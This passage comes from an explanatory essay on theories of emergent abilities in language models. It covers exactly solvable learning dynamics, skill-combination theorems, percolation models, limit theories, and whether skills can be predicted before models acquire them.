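
### A case with an exact solution

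The quantisation model gives the order of learning but not its course. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked this out for the same kind of puzzle. They replaced the neural network with a much simpler system, in which the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers. The larger one number is, the faster the other grows, so progress is slow at first, speeds up, and levels off once the system has nearly mastered the skill:

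strength = 1 / (1 + c × e^(−r × f × t))

Full strength is 1, f is the frequency of the skill in the data, t is training time, r sets the speed of learning, and c depends on the starting strength. If a skill starts at 0.1% of full strength, the first 40% of the time it takes to reach 95% brings it to 5%. A tester who checked only occasionally would see the skill appear suddenly, although the equation is smooth.

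Frequency and time appear in the formula only as a product, so a skill that comes up a third as often takes three times as long to learn. In the main experiment, a skill's frequency was proportional to rank^−1.6, so the second skill should take about three times as long as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long.

Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single puzzle and used the result to set one constant in their model. They then predicted when a network trained on five puzzles would start to solve each of them, and the predictions were close. They did the same for the amount of data and the size of the network, estimating that the network needs about 800 examples and four hidden units for each skill. The times at which skills appeared in a transformer also followed the predicted pattern. Developers would like to do the same with language models, using one ability to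 predict when several others will appear.

The predictions matched the real network well on when learning began, but less well on what followed. The real network took longer than predicted to fully learn a skill, because several of its units learned at different speeds. When the data contained few examples of a skill, the network learned it more abruptly than predicted. Results for different network sizes also varied a good deal between runs.

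The exact solution applies only to the simplified system. Nam and colleagues wrote the skills into that system themselves, so it never has to discover them. Each skill applies only to its own puzzle, so no skill helps or hinders another. In a language model, skills do affect each other. For example, a model that can add single digits has already learned part of what it needs to add long numbers.

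### Combining skills

Many abilities need several skills at once. To understand "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader has to work out that "they" means the councilmen, which takes grammar, a grasp of causes and some knowledge of demonstrations. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses this sentence, a classic example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, to connect loss with understanding. A person asked who feared violence is certain that it was the councilmen, so a model that gives each group a 50% probability has an avoidable loss of 0.69 on that question.

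Avoidable loss is the total loss minus E, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. It changes much faster than the total in percentage terms. In the invented scaling law used earlier, going from one billion to ten billion parameters lowered the total loss by only 9% but the avoidable loss by over 40%. That helps explain how a small improvement in prediction can go with a large change in what a model understands.

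The theory represents language as a network of links between skills and short pieces of text. Each text needs a fixed number of skills, drawn at random, and comes with questions that test whether the model has understood it. Suppose a model fails on 10% of the texts. Arora and Goyal prove that the random draw limits how heavily these failures can be concentrated on the same skills. If each text needs 16 skills, their formula guarantees that for at least 80% of skills, the model fails on no more than 25% of the texts that need each one. If each text needs only eight, the limit rises to 31%.

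The result about combinations follows in a few steps:

1. Suppose a larger model has half the avoidable loss, and fails on 5% of texts instead of 10%.
2. Join the texts in twos. At most 10% of the double texts contain a failure, the same share as before.
3. Each double text needs twice as many skills. Grouped in twos, they make as many random pairs as a single text had skills.
4. The earlier guarantee for single skills therefore applies to pairs of skills in the larger model.

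Halving the avoidable loss again extends the guarantee to combinations of four. With the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, each halving takes about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, and therefore about 100 times the computation.

This implies that models can go beyond their training data. Arora and Goyal imagine a model that handles 10,000 skills well after training on ten billion tokens. A larger model trained on ten trillion tokens should then be competent at most combinations of eight of those skills. There are about 10^32 such combinations, far more than the training text could contain, so the larger model must handle combinations it has never seen.

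Arora and Goyal's theory depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that a model's errors on the questions closely track its avoidable loss. This may fail for particular tests, as it did when copies of Qwen2.5 with similar losses on ordinary text split into two groups on MMLU. The second is that texts mix skills at random, but real texts about contract law rarely need much knowledge of baking. Arora and Goyal allow for separate bodies of text, such as newspapers and computer code, but they can't predict how quickly the loss falls on each.

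They did little to test the theory. They gave one exchange in which a chatbot wrote a few lines meant to show four skills at once, and reported that chatbots get worse at this when the skills are harder or less common. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Yu and colleagues later tested directly whether models can combine language skills in new ways. Success at such a task would support the general idea, but to test the predicted rate, researchers would have to measure how well models combine two, four and eight skills as the models grow. The theorem gives only a minimum rate, so only slower progress would count against it.

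The theory also doesn't explain sudden abilities. Arora and Goyal think that most abilities emerge slowly. Their theory guarantees no skill until the loss is low enough to rule out the possibility that the model fails on every text. The model may have some skill before then, so although this point resembles the threshold that Du and colleagues found at a loss of 2.2, it doesn't explain that threshold.

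### When scattered facts join up

Another use of random links does produce a threshold. Percolation theory studies how links added at random join separate points into clusters. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies it to skills. Skills become linked through the texts in which they occur, and a model can combine any skills that a chain of links connects. The standard formula for large random networks gives these values:

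| Average links per skill | Skills in the largest cluster | Chance that five given skills are all in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

A model cannot do a task that needs five skills until there is more than one link per skill, and then it quickly becomes able to. Scores rise more smoothly on a task that draws on several groups of skills with different thresholds.

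Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They trained small transformers on an invented language with a grammar and rules about which properties each thing can have. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language had 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes, and the training sentences showed only some of the valid pairings of thing and property.

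Suppose the sentences mention walking men, stoic men and walking lawyers. Lawyers are linked to walking, walking to men, and men to being stoic, so a model could infer that lawyers can be stoic too. No such chain links lawyers to ringing, which only telephones do. To make these inferences throughout a class, the model needs to see enough pairs of things and properties to connect most of the class. If E things and K properties are linked at random, a large cluster starts to form once the model has seen about √(E × K) pairs. For a class of 90 things and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

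The theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties will double the number of training steps before the model generalises. Lubana and colleagues found this pattern. Their models learned the grammar after about 100 steps and the rules for subjects, verbs and objects after about 1,000. They learned to generalise about descriptive properties later still, and only the timing of this last change depended on the number of properties. By the end, the models did better than they could have by memorising the pairs they had seen. The researchers tested how the timing changes with the number of properties, but not whether the transition happens at the exact point the formula gives.

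Lubana and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of emergence. An ability counts as emergent only if several tasks improve sharply together and the model learns some structure in the data at the same time. The share of sentences that obey a rule serves as an order parameter, as magnetisation does for iron. This partly meets Krakauer and colleagues' demand for evidence beyond test scores, although Lubana and colleagues measured the structure mainly from what the models wrote.

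Even in a language they had designed themselves, Lubana and colleagues could predict when a model would learn the underlying rule but not when it would be able to use it, which is the ability a user would notice. The models also had to put scrambled words back in order, a task on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. For sentences that describe a thing's properties, this ability did not follow the square-root rule. Quadrupling the number of properties delayed it about eightfold. In a language with twice as many things, the same increase would delay it nearly sixteenfold. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for these figures, but suspect that learning to unscramble interacts with other things the model is learning.

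The theory also assumes that no property belongs to two classes. This was true of the invented language but isn't true of real language, where "big" fits both telephones and lawyers. Chains through words like this would soon connect almost everything, so a connection would no longer show that a pair makes sense. Lubana and colleagues leave real language models to future work and suggest starting with Pythia.

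### General theories from 2026

The most ambitious recent attempt at such a theory is *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026). Shu, Jia and colleagues treat a model's performance as a function of the amount of data, the size of the model and the number of training steps. They propose that emergent intelligence exists only if this function approaches a limit as all three grow without bound, and they equate emergent abilities with the behaviour of an ideal, infinitely deep network at that limit.

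Whether the ideal network exists depends on how much each block of layers can stretch the difference between two inputs. If every block could stretch it by 10%, 100 blocks could enlarge it almost 14,000 times, and the result would never stabilize as more blocks were added. Shu and colleagues report a proof that the ideal network exists if and only if no block beyond some depth stretches differences and the blocks converge quickly enough to a particular kind of operation. They conclude that networks like GPT-2 meet these conditions and networks like GPT-1 do not. They also derive upper bounds on how far a finite model is from the ideal network. These bounds are power laws in data and model size, and they present them as an explanation of the scaling laws.

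The proof concerns whether the limit exists, while the link between that limit and emergent abilities is a definition that readers can reject without rejecting the theorem. A model could approach the limit gradually without ever gaining an ability that smaller models lacked. An ability could also appear suddenly in a model of ordinary size, long before the limit matters. Since the theory describes performance with a single function, it can't distinguish a model that has learned to add from one that has learned to translate. An upper bound on error is also weaker than a forecast, because the true error may be much smaller and fall along a different curve.

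*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) stays closer to the quantisation model. It assumes that a model's capacity and the amount of distinct text jointly limit how many skills the model can learn, and that repeating the same text doesn't create new rare skills. This gives a reason why a larger model should benefit more from more text, an effect that Videau and colleagues found missing from the usual scaling law. The paper proposes a formula for combining the two limits, but notes that other formulas would also fit its assumptions about skills.

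The broadest synthesis, *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes this distinction a rule by separating theorems from informal summaries and from schematic formulas, which are "not asserted as universal equalities outside the stated model".

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* is less general but closer to what a forecaster needs. It points out that both the quantisation model and Arora and Goyal's theory leave open what the basic skills are and how they combine in practice. It uses a model's internal activations to predict how the model's performance on composite tasks develops during training, without assuming an answer to either question. This method bears directly on which skills depend on which others, but someone still has to choose the composite tasks.

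### Would any of them have predicted what helps sight?

Han and colleagues found that adding more reasoning text to a language model's training kept improving its later performance on images, while the benefit of adding visual descriptions soon levelled off. Many people would have guessed the opposite. All four main theories predate that experiment, so we can ask whether any of them could have predicted its result.

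Arora and Goyal's theory comes closest to predicting new abilities in advance. Their theorem implies that, at the same loss, models learn skills better from texts that require more skills. Their example is a college text compared with a primary school text. If a page of mathematics requires more skills than a description of a garden, the theory predicts that the mathematics is better for teaching skills. The theory also allows different kinds of text to share skills, so something learned from proofs could be useful for other kinds of text.

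But a forecaster would have needed to know how many skills each kind of text requires, which nobody had measured. A good description of a garden, for example, may require many. The theorem guarantees competence only on texts like those in training, so the forecaster would also have had to assume that skills learned from text transfer to images. Even then, the theory doesn't explain why the benefit of reasoning text should stop at a share of about 75%.

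A forecaster using the quantisation model could have listed the skills that visual tests need and counted how often each kind of text requires them. Without that list, someone can use the model to explain any result afterwards. For example, they could suggest that a small share of description already contains enough examples of the relevant skills, while the skills in reasoning text are rarer and so need more of it. If description had helped more, they could have suggested the opposite.

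The other two theories would have been less helpful. In the system that Nam and colleagues solved, learning one skill never helps with another, so taken literally it implies that reasoning text does not improve vision. The percolation model might even have predicted that descriptive text would help more, because such text links things to their visible properties.

For a better test, researchers could estimate how many skills a typical passage requires in law, food writing, code and other kinds of text. They could then rank how much each kind should help with images, and publish the ranking before training the models. If the results matched the ranking, they would be the first evidence that a theory of skills can predict something about sight.

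### Can anyone name a skill before a model has it?

Most of this work avoids the first requirement, the list of skills. Nam and colleagues wrote their own puzzles, and Lubana and colleagues designed their own language. Arora and Goyal prove theorems about skills without naming them. Michaud and colleagues searched for skills in ordinary text, but they used a model that had already learned them. Researchers usually name a skill after they have seen a model use it, which is too late to predict it.

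It may be possible to remove this obstacle, at least partly. A skill can be useful for predicting text even if no model has learned it yet. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. As an invented example, suppose a skill would help with one token in ten million, and models usually need 50,000 examples to learn such a skill. A model should then learn it after about 500 billion tokens.

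Someone still has to think of the skill before doing that calculation, but comparing models with people might reveal skills that nobody had listed. Arora and Goyal note that the loss on a word doesn't show how much of it was avoidable, and that finding out requires asking people. Where people are sure of an answer and a model is not, as with Winograd's councilmen, the model probably lacks a skill. Researchers could collect passages where this happens and look for what they have in common. This would work only for skills that people have and can show by answering questions.

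New abilities may also be mostly new combinations of old skills. If small models already have those skills, a researcher could list the combinations in advance. Choosing among them would be hard, because 10,000 skills form about 50 million pairs, and few are likely to matter.

However, there may be no fixed list of skills to find. Michaud and colleagues concede that larger networks might learn in a wholly different way instead of adding to the skills that smaller ones have. Arora and Goyal think it may be impossible to unify existing theories of language skills, and they have no doubt that well-trained models have discovered many skills that nobody has named. For example, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied learned to add by using rotations. A list drawn up in advance would have included addition but probably not this method, and when a network learns a skill may depend on the method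 it uses.

Even a complete list of skills would leave some abilities unforeseen, because a skill can be useful for tasks nobody considered. For example, finding patterns in a sequence is useful for compressing photographs. To predict abilities that extend to a new kind of data, a theory would have to describe what each skill does in enough detail to work out where else it applies.

Mendeleev's periodic table had gaps for undiscovered elements, and it connected an element's place to its weight and chemical behaviour. The quantisation model also has places for unknown skills. It implies, for example, that there is a skill ranked 5,001 and gives how often text requires it, but it connects that rank to nothing else about the skill. A developer using such a theory might predict how many new skills a larger model will learn, but not whether one of them will help it to see.
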